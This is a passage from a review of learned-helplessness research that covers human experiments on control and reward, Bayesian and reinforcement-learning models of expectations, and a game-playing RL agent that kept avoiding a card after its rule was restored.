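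However, the students with the useless button heard more noise. Each burst lasted five seconds for them and 1.4 seconds on average for the other noise group. The two groups rated the tone equally unpleasant, but the extra noise could still have had an effect.

Before the knob task, Hiroto also told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill and the other half that it was a guessing game. A warning light gave them five seconds to prevent each tone. Students told it was a guessing game prevented the tone on 3.2 trials on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. They did not fail more often to stop a tone once it had started, so the instructions had a narrower effect than the useless button.

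### From noise to puzzles and back

Hiroto's two tasks both involved stopping a noise by hand. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) tested whether the deficit would carry over to a different kind of task. They ran four experiments, each with three groups of eight students. The training used either noise or puzzles, and so did the test.

The noise training used a yoked design, which Hiroto's earlier experiment had lacked. In the puzzle training, students saw pairs of patterns that differed in features such as letter, colour and border, and had to work out which feature the experimenter had chosen as correct. One group had no correct feature to find. The experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" to these students according to a fixed list, and rejected whatever answer they gave at the end.

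The test was either the sliding knob or a set of 20 anagrams. All the anagrams had their letters scrambled in the same order, so a student who turned IARDT into TRIAD could use the same rule on the rest.

The deficit carried over between tasks in both directions. Students who had worked on unsolvable puzzles were worse at stopping the noise, and students who had heard unstoppable noise solved fewer anagrams and took longer over them. A habit of sitting still or leaving a button alone could hardly explain trouble with anagrams. But the noise group did not take reliably longer to discover the rule for the letter order, so the evidence for slower learning was weaker than the evidence for poorer performance. Students in all groups reported trying equally hard.

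Unsolvable puzzles had no reliable effect on anagrams, even though anagrams were the more similar task. Hiroto and Seligman repeated that experiment with four unsolvable puzzles instead of three and found a deficit. They changed and reran only the experiment that had shown no reliable effect, with eight students in each group, which makes a chance result more likely.

The puzzle training also mixed lack of control with failure, as Hejka (1994) points out in a thesis reviewing this research, *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*. An experimenter who keeps rejecting a student's answers may lower the student's confidence in their own ability. Sedek and Kofta avoided this in 1990 by giving people inconsistent information about a series of figures and never commenting on their answers. These people still did worse on a later button-pressing task, so the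 effect did not depend on telling them they had failed.

Most of the effects in people are modest, and none resembles the behavior of the dogs that lay still through repeated shocks. Hejka cites Miller and Norman's calculation that two of the groups in Hiroto and Seligman's study differed by only 0.7 seconds in average response time (8 versus 7.3 seconds).

### How similar the new task must be

Other researchers found much less transfer between tasks. In 1978 Tiggemann and Winefield reported strong helplessness effects when the test task resembled the training task, but none when it did not. Helplessness can also depend on who sets the task. In a 1973 experiment by Dweck and Reppucci that Hejka describes, one teacher gave children unsolvable problems while another gave them solvable ones. When the first teacher switched to solvable problems, the children did badly, though they still solved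 almost identical problems from the second teacher. They seem to have learned what to expect from each teacher.

Hiroto and Seligman acknowledged that their students saw the noise and the puzzles as parts of one experiment. The students could have concluded that nothing they did worked in that laboratory, but kept their expectations about other situations. In 1975, Roth and Kubal partly addressed this possibility by presenting the test as part of a separate experiment. Uncontrollable training still affected performance on the test, and the effect was larger when they had described the training as important.

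Training can also affect mood, which could influence how people perform a later task even if their expectations have not changed. Tuffin, Hesketh and Podd (1985), in *Experimentally induced learned helplessness*, found more anxiety, depression and hostility after training in which feedback did not depend on people's answers.

The effect of uncontrollable training also depends on how loud the sound is. In Hejka's own experiments, uncontrollable training on complex tasks made people worse at later escaping a quiet sound only if the training sound had been loud. When the test sound was loud, the same kind of training improved performance. An expectation that actions have no effect should not depend on loudness like this, so at least some of the changes must have another cause.

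### Global and stable causes

In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) proposed that how far helplessness spreads depends on how people explain their lack of control. People who notice that nothing they do affects an outcome look for a cause, and the cause they settle on shapes what they expect in future.

Abramson and colleagues call a cause "global" if it affects many kinds of task and "specific" if it affects only one. Their main example is a student who does badly on the mathematics part of an entrance exam and must take the verbal part an hour later. If the student blames a lack of intelligence, a global cause, the verbal part will seem hopeless too, but a student who blames a lack of mathematical ability, a specific cause, has no reason to expect trouble with it.

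Causes also differ in how long they last. A student who blames exhaustion may expect to do badly for the rest of the day but not when retaking the exam months later. Exhaustion is a global but "unstable" cause, while a lack of mathematical ability is specific but "stable". The theory predicts the widest and longest-lasting helplessness when people see the cause as global and stable.

People may also blame either themselves or their circumstances. According to Abramson and colleagues, which one they blame affects their self-esteem but does not determine whether they stop trying. A father may give up because he believes nobody can cure his child's leukaemia, and a student may give up because he believes he can't pass an exam that others can, but only the student has reason to think less of himself.

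Researchers can usually undo the effect by telling people afterwards that the puzzle had no solution. According to the theory, this works because people can then attribute their failure to a specific cause, an impossible puzzle set by a psychologist, rather than a global one such as stupidity.

It may also explain the conflicting results on transfer. Hejka reviews a 1984 experiment by Alloy, Peterson, Abramson and Seligman. After uncontrollable noise, people who usually favoured global explanations did worse on both the sliding knob and the anagrams, while those who favoured specific explanations did worse only on the knob task, which resembled the training. Several other studies found that encouraging people to see the cause of a failure as global made them do worse on a later task.

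The evidence is less consistent on how this works. Hejka cites one study that found no consistent relation among performance, explanations and expectations, and another in which people's preference for global or specific explanations did not affect how well they could detect control. Researchers can also easily explain results after the fact. In one experiment, failing at simple tasks impaired later performance, but failing at complex tasks did not. Abramson and colleagues plausibly suggested that people blame themselves for failing at something easy, but researchers could have explained the opposite result just as easily by saying that complex tasks seem a better test of intelligence.

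### When rewards are rare

Abramson and colleagues cited several experiments in which people performed worse after receiving good outcomes regardless of what they did, and one that found otherwise. In most helplessness experiments, though, people without control are also rewarded less for trying. They might give up because they expect their actions to make no difference, or because trying has rarely been rewarded.

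In *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*, Teodorescu and Erev (2014) designed a game to separate these possibilities. Each of 120 students saw a grid of 120 keys and chose one on each of 100 trials. Students lost 1 point for trying a new key and won 11 points with probability p, so a new key earned them 11p − 1 points on average. Choosing a key they had already tried didn't change their score. The researchers set p at 0.1, 0.2 or 1 for different students, so exploring was always worthwhile for those who had control.

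Half the students were yoked to a partner for the first 50 trials. They received a reward whenever the partner did, whichever key they chose, but still lost a point for each new key, so their best choice was to stop exploring. For the last 50 trials they had the same control as everyone else, though nobody told them about the change.

| Chance of reward from a new key | Students with control throughout | Students yoked for the first half |
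|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Exploration fell from about 70 to 40 per cent of trials | Fell by a similar amount |
| 20 per cent | Stayed at about 70 per cent | Fell to about 40 per cent and stayed low at first after control returned |
| 100 per cent | Stayed high | Fell, then recovered as soon as control returned |

The usual helplessness pattern appeared only in the middle row. When rewards were rare, even students with full control gave up on exploration that would have earned them rewards. A period without control had no lasting effect when every new key gave a reward.

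Teodorescu and Erev explain this by proposing that people decide based on a few remembered attempts. Suppose a student recalls three. If one new key in ten gives a reward, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of the three did, so exploring seems to waste points. If one in five does, the chance is 51 per cent. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, they also found that exploration depended more on the most common outcome than on the average one.

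The same reasoning can also explain the yoked students' results. At the 20 per cent setting, their partners tried new keys on about 70 per cent of trials, so they won on about 14 per cent. The yoked students therefore saw a reward after roughly 14 per cent of their new keys instead of 20 per cent, which raises the chance of remembering three losses to 64 per cent. A computer model based on small samples reproduced the main results without representing control.

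Students' beliefs about control did not match their behaviour either. The students rated how much outcomes had depended on their actions and predicted the results of another player's choices. The ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. The predictions differed mainly in the condition where every new key gave a reward, and no lasting helplessness appeared in that condition.

This is good evidence that scarce reward alone can stop people exploring. The evidence that beliefs about control play no part is weaker, because the students reported those beliefs only at the end, after everyone had experienced control. The ratings did not distinguish students who had lacked control for 50 trials from those who had always had it, so they may have been too insensitive. The game also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measured how long an effect persisted, not whether it transferred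 to a new task.

### Steering a system with weak controls

In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley (2026) reached a different conclusion with a task that required more understanding. Their 93 participants watched three sliders, X, Y and Z, which moved by themselves and influenced one another. Participants could give up 1 point to move X or Y, and earned 5 points for every 2.5-second step in which Z was inside a target region. There were three training rounds and three test rounds, and the pattern of influences changed from round to round.

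In the simplest case, where only X affects Z, the change in Z at each step is

ΔZ = ω(θX − Z) + noise.

Here θ is the strength of X's influence, and ω sets how quickly Z responds. In the high-control groups θ was 1, so setting X to 50 drew Z towards 50, the centre of the target. In the low-control groups θ changed at random at every step and averaged 0.25, and the noise was much larger. Setting X to 50 then drew Z towards only 12.5 on average. Everyone had high control in the test rounds.

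The researchers also varied the size of the target, which ran from 30 to 70 for some participants and from 40 to 60 for others. People who had trained with low control intervened less in the test (coefficient −4.57, p = .010). The size of the target had no detectable effect on how much people intervened (coefficient −0.68, p = .696), although a larger target made them feel more in control.

During training, the low-control groups made 2,636 interventions, almost as many as the 2,696 in the high-control groups, so a habit of inaction learned in training is unlikely to explain the later difference between them. But there was no unexposed group, so the difference may have arisen because high control encouraged people, rather than because low control discouraged them.

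Low control also made rewards rarer, as the counts that Hew and Bramley report for training show:

| Training condition | Interventions | Share followed by a reward |
|---|---|---|
| High control, large target | 1,242 | 28 per cent |
| High control, small target | 1,454 | 17 per cent |
| Low control, large target | 1,512 | 10 per cent |
| Low control, small target | 1,124 | 5 per cent |

Scarce reward could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of control. But the smaller target also cut the success rate considerably, and it had no detectable effect on later interventions. The estimate of that effect is imprecise, with a margin of error of about ±3.4 interventions, so a moderate effect remains possible.

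### Why the two studies may disagree

In the slider experiment, control changed between training and test, but the target stayed the same size, so any expectation of scarce reward that people formed with a small target was still correct in the test. The experiment could therefore show whether an expectation of low control persisted after control improved, but not whether an expectation of scarce reward persisted after reward became easier to get. A small target may also have opposing effects, discouraging people but requiring more corrections to keep Z inside it.

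The range of rewards may matter as well. In the key game, losing control had an effect at one reward rate but not at higher or lower rates. Hew and Bramley used two target sizes, so they might easily have missed such a pattern, and they acknowledge that target size is an imprecise way to vary reward. They also acknowledge that their low-control condition combined weak, erratic influence with extra noise, so they cannot tell which mattered.

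The tasks also gave people different reasons to act. The keys offered only a chance of points, while the sliders also had a hidden structure to work out. People with the small target were better at identifying the causal links in that structure, and curiosity about how it worked may have kept them intervening when rewards were scarce. Both experiments support the view that past experience can make people try too little, but neither fully separates the effect of expecting little control from that of expecting little reward.

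### Estimating control without rewards

One way around the problem is to remove rewards from the test. In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022) asked people to explore a simple environment of three shapes, a square, a circle and a triangle. On each trial, a person saw one shape and chose a colour, and then the next shape appeared. Under some rules the chosen colour determined the next shape, while under others the current shape alone determined it. The rules changed without warning, and no choice earned a reward.

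Every few trials, the researchers asked what would follow if the person chose, say, blue while looking at the circle, and what would follow if they chose yellow. Whether the two answers differed indicated whether the person thought their choice mattered.

People's answers fitted a model that makes two predictions at once. An "actor" predicts the next shape s′ from the current shape s and the action a, while a "spectator" ignores the action. A running estimate of influence, Ω, moves towards the difference between the probabilities that the two assigned to what happened:

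Ω ← Ω + α[P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s) − Ω].

The learning rate α sets how quickly the estimate changes. If the actor gave the next shape a probability of 0.9 and the spectator gave it 0.5, the difference of 0.4 is evidence of control. If both gave it 0.9, the action added nothing to the prediction. The person relies mainly on the actor once Ω passes a threshold, which varies from person to person. With a difference of 0.4, someone with a threshold of 0.2 would soon conclude that they had control, but someone with a threshold of 0.5 would not. Brain scans of 32 people linked the difference between the two predictions to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the region that detects control over shock in rats.

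In a further experiment, 54 people received mild electric shocks before the task. Half could learn which key prevented the shock, and the other half received a yoked series of shocks that they could not prevent. Afterwards, the yoked group had a higher threshold, meaning they needed more evidence before concluding that their choices mattered. They also gave identical answers for the two colours more often, though this difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test (p = .045).

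The groups predicted the next shape about equally well (61 per cent correct for the yoked group, 65 per cent for the other), so there was no sign of a general loss of learning ability. An expectation of poor rewards is also an unlikely explanation, because nothing in the task earned a reward. Of the human experiments described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that an expectation of low control can carry over to a different task. Its main limitation is again the lack of an unexposed group.

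### Restoring control

Passivity can disappear quickly when people have a reason to keep trying. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (Wang and Delgado, 2021), 22 people chose between two buttons each time a coloured shape appeared. Pressing "give up" led to two seconds of an unpleasant tone. Pressing "avoid" prevented the tone if it worked and led to four seconds of it if it did not. The researchers told people that avoiding the tone depended on pressing the button at the right moment.

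At first, people tried to avoid the tone on about 12 of 16 trials, and no attempt worked. When a new shape appeared and attempts still failed, they tried on an average of 9.14 trials. The researchers then introduced another new shape and let about half of the attempts succeed, although the first attempt always failed. Attempts rose to an average of 14.64 out of 16.

The recovery was large, but when control returned, the success rate also rose from zero to about half. People may have responded to the successes without changing any general belief about control. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group. Giving up had also been sensible while every attempt failed, because it halved the length of the tone.

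Once half the attempts worked, trying led to an average of about two seconds of tone, the same as giving up. People still tried almost every time, perhaps because they valued the chance of silence or of influencing the outcome. They could discover that trying worked only because they had not stopped completely, as the chronically passive dogs had.

### Varying control and reward separately

An experiment on machines can avoid much of this confusion by training copies of an agent under four conditions, with or without control and with plentiful or scarce reward. Suppose a light shows which of two buttons is correct. For the copies with control, the correct button gives a reward 80 per cent of the time when reward is plentiful and 20 per cent when it is scarce, while the wrong button never gives one. Each of these copies has a yoked partner that receives the same rewards as the copy, whichever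 button the partner presses.

All the copies then enter a new room where acting works equally well and brings the same reward for every copy. If an expectation of low control has carried over, both yoked copies should act less than an unexposed copy, even the one that received plenty of reward. Both copies trained on scarce rewards should act less than the unexposed copy if an expectation of low reward has carried over, even the one that had control.

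Pressing a button should carry no penalty during training. Otherwise, losing control also makes acting worse than doing nothing, as it did in the key game. Researchers should also record how often each action is followed by a reward, because two agents can receive the same total reward even if their attempts succeed at different rates.

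## Mathematical models of expectations learned from experience

Experiments on helplessness often change control and reward together, but in a mathematical model researchers can represent expectations about control and reward as separate quantities and calculate how an agent should act given each one. With such models, it is fairly easy to explain why an agent might stop acting after a period without control, but harder to explain why it would stay passive for long once control returns.

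### Control as a prior about outcomes

Huys and colleagues modelled an agent that plays slot machines with unknown payouts. If the agent believes it has control, it expects a machine to go on paying what it has paid before. If it believes it has little control, it expects the payouts to vary widely whatever it has seen so far. Suppose the agent has played a machine N times, and N(r) of those plays paid the reward r. The model gives the chance that the next play will pay r as

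P(r) = [αB(r) + N(r)] / (α + N).

Here B(r) is the probability the agent assigns to reward r on a machine it has never tried. In the simplest case, every possible reward is equally likely. The number α is the weight of this starting assumption, measured in plays. When α is zero, the agent expects a machine to repeat its first payout forever. When α is very large, the agent learns almost nothing from past payouts, so a large α represents low control.

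In an example from the paper, a machine can pay anything from 1 to 5. In five plays, it has paid 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. The agent has never tried the machine next to it. The table shows the results for two values of α.

| | High control (α = 1) | Low control (α = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the familiar machine pays 4 next | 53 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Expected reward from the familiar machine | 3.17 | 3.04 |
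| Expected reward from the untried machine | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Expected total from two plays, familiar machine first | 6.34 | 6.09 |
| Expected total from two plays, untried machine first | 6.40 | 6.05 |

With one play left, both agents should choose the familiar machine. With two left, the high-control agent does better by trying the new one first. If the new machine pays 5, the agent raises its estimate from 3 to 4 and plays it again. If it pays 3 or less, the agent goes back to the familiar one. For the low-control agent, a payout of 5 raises the estimate only to 3.10, so it gains almost nothing from finding a good machine, because it doubts the machine will stay good.

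The low-control agent therefore stops exploring even though it does not expect untried machines to pay badly. It can even be too optimistic. After a machine has paid 1 five times in a row, the high-control agent expects 1.33 from the next play, while the low-control agent expects 2.60.

An observer could mistake a large α for a reduced ability to learn. After five plays, experience makes up five sixths of the high-control agent's forecast but only a fifth of the low-control agent's, although both update correctly from their starting assumptions. Erratic payouts also count as a lack of control in the model, so an agent that doubts its influence can't be distinguished from one that expects a noisy environment.

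### Depressed patients in an imaginary casino

Huys and colleagues tested the model on 15 people with major depression and 17 healthy people. Each person imagined visiting 100 casino rooms, with eight plays in each room and payouts between 0 and 9 points. The screen always showed one machine the person had not tried. Payouts were very erratic in the first 50 rooms and fairly consistent in the last 50.

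The patients were more likely than the healthy people to leave a machine that had rewarded them well and to stay with one that had rewarded them badly, as an agent with a large α would be. But a person who cares little about points would also choose this way. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave everyone 300 choices between two stacks of cards, which measured sensitivity to reward independently of beliefs about control. People who reported less enjoyment of life were less sensitive to reward, while those who scored higher on a hopelessness questionnaire acted as though they had less control. The relation between hopelessness and control was much stronger in the later, consistent rooms.

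That pattern resembles an expectation of low control that outlasted the conditions in which it was correct. However, everyone visited the erratic rooms first, and the data do not show whether those rooms created the expectation or people arrived with it. The sample was also small. A classifier using only the two behavioural measures correctly classified 83 per cent of participants as patients or healthy volunteers, but Huys and colleagues did not report testing it on new people. The patients were older than the volunteers and, for ethical reasons, played without pay. The main results held after correcting for age, and they also held among the patients alone.

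### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

The casino model gives the agent a prior but does not explain where it came from. Huys and Dayan (2009) and *Learned helplessness and generalization* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) treat this prior as learned. According to Granwald and colleagues' summary of this work, an agent in an uncontrollable environment learns a pessimistic prior about whether its actions will succeed, and helplessness follows because the prior generalises to other settings. In hierarchical models like these, the agent learns about both its current task and what tasks are usually like.

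The simplest version is a tally of tasks. Suppose the agent starts as though it had already met one controllable task and one uncontrollable task, which statisticians write as a Beta(1,1) prior. After c controllable and u uncontrollable tasks, the chance it gives to having control in the next one is

p = (1 + c) / (2 + c + u).

Nine uncontrollable tasks lower p from 1/2 to 1/11, and nine controllable ones raise it to 10/11. Suppose that in the next task a press carries a penalty of 0.2 and, if the agent has control, raises the chance of a reward of 1 by 0.8. The expected value of a press is then 0.8p − 0.2. An agent trained on the uncontrollable tasks values a press at −0.13 and does nothing, while one trained on the controllable tasks values it at +0.53 and presses.

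The amount of reward in earlier tasks does not affect this tally. Nine rooms that gave plenty of rewards whatever the agent did lower p exactly as much as nine rooms that gave none. Modeling an expectation of low reward would require a separate tally of how often rewards arrive.

In this model, pessimism about new tasks depends more on the number of uncontrollable tasks an agent has seen than on the time it spent in each. An agent that presses a useless button 900 times in one room becomes certain about that room, but it has still seen only one uncontrollable task. It enters the next room with p at 1/3 and values a press at +0.07, so it should keep trying. Many short uncontrollable tasks should therefore produce much wider pessimism than one long one. Yet a single session in the hammock made most of Seligman and Maier's yoked dogs passive in the shuttle box. The model can fit that result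 only if the dogs treated the shuttle box as more of the same task or counted each shock as a separate task.

This kind of model can represent Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale's distinction between global and specific causes. Blaming a specific cause lowers the tally for one kind of task, and blaming a global cause lowers it for every kind.

Earlier control also has a protective effect in the tally, because nine uncontrollable tasks leave p at 1/11 on their own but at 1/2 after nine controllable ones. But the order and timing of the tasks make no difference to p. Rats do not seem to weigh the two kinds of experience equally, since one experience of control affected them for weeks longer than one experience of helplessness.

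### When a pessimist should test anyway

An agent that looks only at the next press will never press while p is below 1/4. An agent that looks further ahead should also count what a press could teach it. Suppose that one press reveals whether the agent has control. If it does, every press is worth 0.6, and if it does not, the agent loses 0.2 once and then stops. With T trials left, including the present one, a test is worth

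0.6pT − 0.2(1 − p).

At p = 1/11, the test loses slightly with three trials left (−0.02) and gains slightly with four (+0.04). So an agent that has seen only uncontrollable tasks should still press once if at least four trials remain. Even after 99 uncontrollable tasks, 34 remaining trials are enough to justify a test. A pessimistic prior can explain a slow start, but it can't by itself explain why an agent never tries in hundreds of trials.

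The calculation depends on the agent believing that a test would be conclusive. The low-control agent in the casino doesn't believe this, because it expects a machine's next payout to have little to do with its last one. An agent that carries over an estimate based on 50 failed presses doesn't believe it either, because it needs a dozen successes before pressing looks worthwhile. Both agents expect to learn little from one try, which preserves their pessimism far better than a low estimate does.

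Bad luck can also make an agent give up on a working button. Suppose a working button gives the reward on 80 per cent of presses, and no reward ever arrives without a press. For the agent with p at 1/11, one press is still just worthwhile when four trials remain. If that press fails, p falls to 1/51, and another press is worthwhile only if at least 21 trials remain. In a room with ten trials, then, the agent presses once, and in one out of five rooms with a working button it gives up for good. An agent that uses the same rule but starts at 10/11 can have two failures in a row and still put its chance of control at 2/7, which is high enough to justify the next press.

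### Why mistaken beliefs last

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called a related problem the "hot stove effect" and offered it as an explanation of why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell explains the mechanism in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Because a learner returns to options it thinks are good and avoids those it thinks are bad, it discovers when it has overestimated an option, but its underestimates remain.

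The effect can be large even when no agent starts out pessimistic. Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.2, while doing nothing gives 0. Each agent keeps choosing the option until its total reward falls below zero, then never chooses it again. On average, 40% of agents quit after the first try and two thirds eventually quit, even though the option is always better on average than doing nothing.

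Denrell extends the argument to learners that keep trying an option they dislike, but less often. Suppose each agent tries the same option once, then nine more times if it won or once more if it lost. The agents that won first end with an average estimate of 0.28, close to the true average of 0.2, while those that lost first end at −0.4. The average across all agents is about 0.01, so the option looks nearly worthless on average even though every agent tried it at least twice.

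Consistent with this account, Hew and Bramley found that people who had trained with low control intervened less in the test rounds of their slider game and improved more slowly within a round. Those who had trained with low control and a small target scored no better than a simulated player who never touched the sliders. Making fewer attempts would slow learning, but the experiment did not establish that this was the cause.

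An agent can also act constantly and learn nothing about control, because to know whether an action matters, it has to compare what happens with and without it. Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, studied this problem with a game played by 90 people aged 8 to 25. Players chose between coloured planes that flew among three islands. One pilot's route depended on the colour of the plane, and the other followed a fixed route whatever the player chose. From the lighthouse island, the pink plane went to the palm-tree island under either pilot, so choosing it revealed nothing about control. The green plane went to the volcano island under one pilot and to the palm-tree island under the other. Older players more often picked the plane whose destination depended on the pilot, while younger ones relied more on evidence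 from random choices.

Random choice is a less efficient way to learn, but it does not require the player to suspect there is anything to learn. This makes it useful against pessimism, because a confident pessimist sees no reason to test.

### A prior shared by two tasks

Granwald and colleagues used a model in which passivity leaves beliefs exactly as they were. It starts with A imaginary successes and B imaginary failures, and estimates the chance that an attempt will work as

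(A + successes) / (A + B + successes + failures).

Each attempt adds to one of the two counts, and a passive choice adds to neither. The larger A and B are, the more firmly a person holds the prior. Someone who starts with 2.7 successes and 6.3 failures expects attempts to work 30 per cent of the time, and one success raises that to 37 per cent. Someone who starts with 0.3 and 0.7 has the same expectation, but one success raises it to 65 per cent.

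In each round, participants met 12 robbers and 12 failing factory machines, each with its own hidden chance of success. They could keep a gain in the robber task but only limit losses in the factory task. Their starting expectations, or priors, in the two tasks were correlated, at 0.36 in the first round and 0.56 in the second. This is consistent with the finding that a single prior shared by both tasks fitted their choices best. When 101 of the participants returned about 16 days later, their priors were still similar (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). People also seemed to return to their prior with each new robber or machine instead of carrying over what they had learned from the last one.

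This is good evidence that people bring a fairly stable general expectation to unfamiliar tasks. It does not show that uncontrollable events created the expectation, because the researchers measured priors without trying to change them. The tasks also cannot separate low control from low reward. A passive choice always led to the bad outcome, so a person who doubted that an attempt would work expected both little control and little reward. Somebody who expects gambles in general to turn out badly would make the same choices as somebody who expects to have no influence.

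For the factory task, the best-fitting model also included a tendency to act or hold back regardless of the stakes. Expectation and habit can therefore both affect the same choices, and a researcher who leaves habit out of the model may mistake some of it for pessimism. The prior was only weakly related to mood. More optimistic people reported slightly more positive feelings in the first round (a correlation of 0.12) and at the follow-up (0.23), but not in the second round.

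### Reflexes when action seems useless

Believing that it has little control can change how an agent chooses as well as how often it acts. In *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (2013), Lieder, Goodman and Huys pointed out that the less control an agent has, the less it can gain by choosing one action over another. If its best action raises the chance of a reward of 1 by only 0.1 over its worst, deliberation that subtracts 0.15 from the reward can never be worthwhile. An agent that believes it has this little control should therefore think less and choose more carelessly. In their simulations, agents that perceived a lack of control were less likely to repeat a choice that had gone well and less likely to avoid one that had gone badly, a pattern also seen in depressed patients.

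Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, asked what guides behavior when deliberate choice looks pointless. Animals have built-in tendencies to approach signs of reward and withdraw from signs of punishment, even when this works against them. For example, newborn chicks struggled to learn to walk away from a cup of food that retreated whenever they approached it. Psychologists call such responses "Pavlovian" and use "instrumental" for actions an animal chooses for their consequences.

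In Dorfman and Gershman's model, a Pavlovian predictor learns how much reward follows each cue, and an instrumental predictor learns how much follows each combination of cue and action. The agent values an action a in response to a cue s as

V(s, a) = wV_P(s, a) + (1 − w)V_I(s, a),

where V_P and V_I are the Pavlovian and instrumental values and w is the agent's current belief that its actions make no difference. The agent raises w when the cue alone predicts rewards better, and lowers it when knowing the action helps.

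Suppose pressing a key after a blue square brings a reward 25 per cent of the time, and holding back brings one 75 per cent of the time. If the agent has done each equally often, a reward has followed the blue square half the time. The Pavlovian value of pressing is then 0.5, while that of holding back is always zero. With weight w on the Pavlovian value, pressing is worth 0.5w + 0.25(1 − w) and holding back is worth 0.75(1 − w). Once w exceeds one half, the agent presses, even though it has correctly learned that holding back brings a reward three times as often.

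Two online experiments, which analysed data from 185 and 129 people, supported the prediction. Each person had to press for one coloured square and hold back for another. For a third square, pressing earned a reward 50 per cent of the time under low control and 80 per cent under high control. The bias towards pressing for the other two squares was stronger under low control. The effects were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations), and the bias faded over the trials, as the model predicts when people gather evidence that their choices matter.

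In these experiments, low control made people act more, so an expectation of low control need not look like passivity when the situation offers rewards. Dorfman and Gershman expected the reverse with punishments, where the reflex is to hold back, but neither experiment used punishments. The experiments also tested how control affected behavior within a task, but not whether that effect carried over to a new one. The starting value of w could represent a longer history, but a version of the model that fitted this value to the data did worse than one that fixed it in advance.

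### Default passivity as a prior

The obvious way to represent Maier and Seligman's default-passivity account in a hierarchical model is to start the agent's tally with mostly uncontrollable tasks. The next table compares two agents. One starts as though it had met three controllable tasks and one uncontrollable task, and the other as though it had met one controllable task and nine uncontrollable ones. As before, each press subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total reward and, if the task is controllable, raises the chance of a reward of 1 by 0.8.

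| History | Optimistic start: belief in control (value of a press) | Low start: belief in control (value of a press) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 per cent (+0.40) | 10 per cent (−0.12) |
| Nine uncontrollable tasks | 23 per cent (−0.02) | 5 per cent (−0.16) |
| Nine controllable tasks | 92 per cent (+0.54) | 53 per cent (+0.22) |

With a low starting expectation, only a history of control changes behaviour. Rats competing for a warm spot showed this pattern, with yoked and unshocked animals doing equally badly. But in the original shuttle-box experiment, the unshocked dogs escaped about as well as the dogs that had controlled their shocks, which requires a high starting expectation. To fit both results, the animals would need different starting expectations for different kinds of task.

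According to the revised account, prolonged shock sets off a passive response that experience of control can hold back; animals do not begin every task expecting to have no control. A model of this account therefore needs another quantity, S, for the strength of the passive response. S grows during uncontrollable shock, is subtracted from the value of acting, and fades with time. Suppose an animal with the optimistic start values an escape attempt at +0.40, shock has raised S to 0.8, and S halves every day. The attempt is worth −0.40 straight after the shock, zero a day later and +0.20 after two days. The animal recovers without having learned anything, as most of Overmier and Seligman's dogs did within 48 hours. The tally cannot produce that recovery, since time alone adds no tasks to it.

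It is harder to tell a belief from a stress response in people. In an experiment by Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, participants needed more evidence before concluding that they had control after receiving shocks they could not prevent. Neuroscience News' *How Does the Brain Know Whether Our Actions Actually Make a Difference?* reports that Ligneul considers it possible that high stress impairs people's thinking, but more likely that they are applying a reasonable prior from an uncontrollable situation to the next one. However, the shocks had more effect on people who already had higher general stress, which a stress response would explain more directly.

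The two mechanisms can also work together, as they may have in the dogs that stayed passive for a week. When these dogs first entered the shuttle box, a day after the hammock, S would still have been high, so they gave up early and had only failed attempts to learn from. By the following week the stress response would have faded, but the dogs would still have had a low estimate of their chances in that box.

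## Trial-and-error agents without language

An artificial agent has no stress response that could wear off, so if it stays passive after conditions improve, the passivity must come from what it stored during training. How long the passivity lasts and how far it spreads depend on how that information is stored.

### One value for each situation

The simplest way to store learned values is a table with a separate value for each action in each situation. In the earlier Q-learning example, the agent's value for pressing a useless button had fallen to −0.2. Once each press earned a net 0.8, the agent needed only three presses to prefer pressing again. If the agent picks at random between pressing and waiting on 5 per cent of steps, it presses about once every 40 steps and recovers in about 120 steps.

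The length of the bad period hardly affects how long this agent takes to recover. Once the value has settled at −0.2, another thousand useless presses don't change it, whereas an agent that counts successes and failures becomes more certain with every failure. The size of the penalty matters more. After a penalty of 2 per press, the same agent would need 12 presses to recover, or about 480 steps.

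The table also limits the pessimism to the room where it was learned, because a new room has its own entries. It can't hold an expectation of low control either, because it records only how much reward followed each action. Pessimism can spread only if experience in one room changes something the agent also uses in other rooms, such as the weights of a neural network or a prior learned over many tasks.

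### Shared weights

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, studied SpireZero, an agent that stores everything it learns in one network. SpireZero learned the card game *Slay the Spire 2* entirely from its own play. Players build a deck from the cards the game offers them, and its developers change the rules every few weeks. One update weakened a card called Forgotten Ritual, which had always given the player energy for playing other cards. After the update, it gave energy only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn.

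SpireZero had been taking Forgotten Ritual at three of every four opportunities. After the rule change, that rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The researchers then restored the original rule, but the agent refused the card all 156 times it was offered. When they resumed training, it kept refusing the card for about 200 million decisions and took 400 to 500 million to return to half its former rate. The recovery began with the few times the game itself put a copy into the agent's hand.

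This is the hot stove effect in a strong agent, and it shows that avoidance can last long after its cause is gone. But the avoidance did not spread. The adapted agent played the old version of the game as well as an agent that had never left it, and its internal representations had changed most for the two cards that the update had altered for that character. Shared weights can allow such transfer but do not guarantee it. The experiment does not show whether SpireZero expected the card to be useless or had a habit of passing it over, because its training method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and the researchers measured only its choices.

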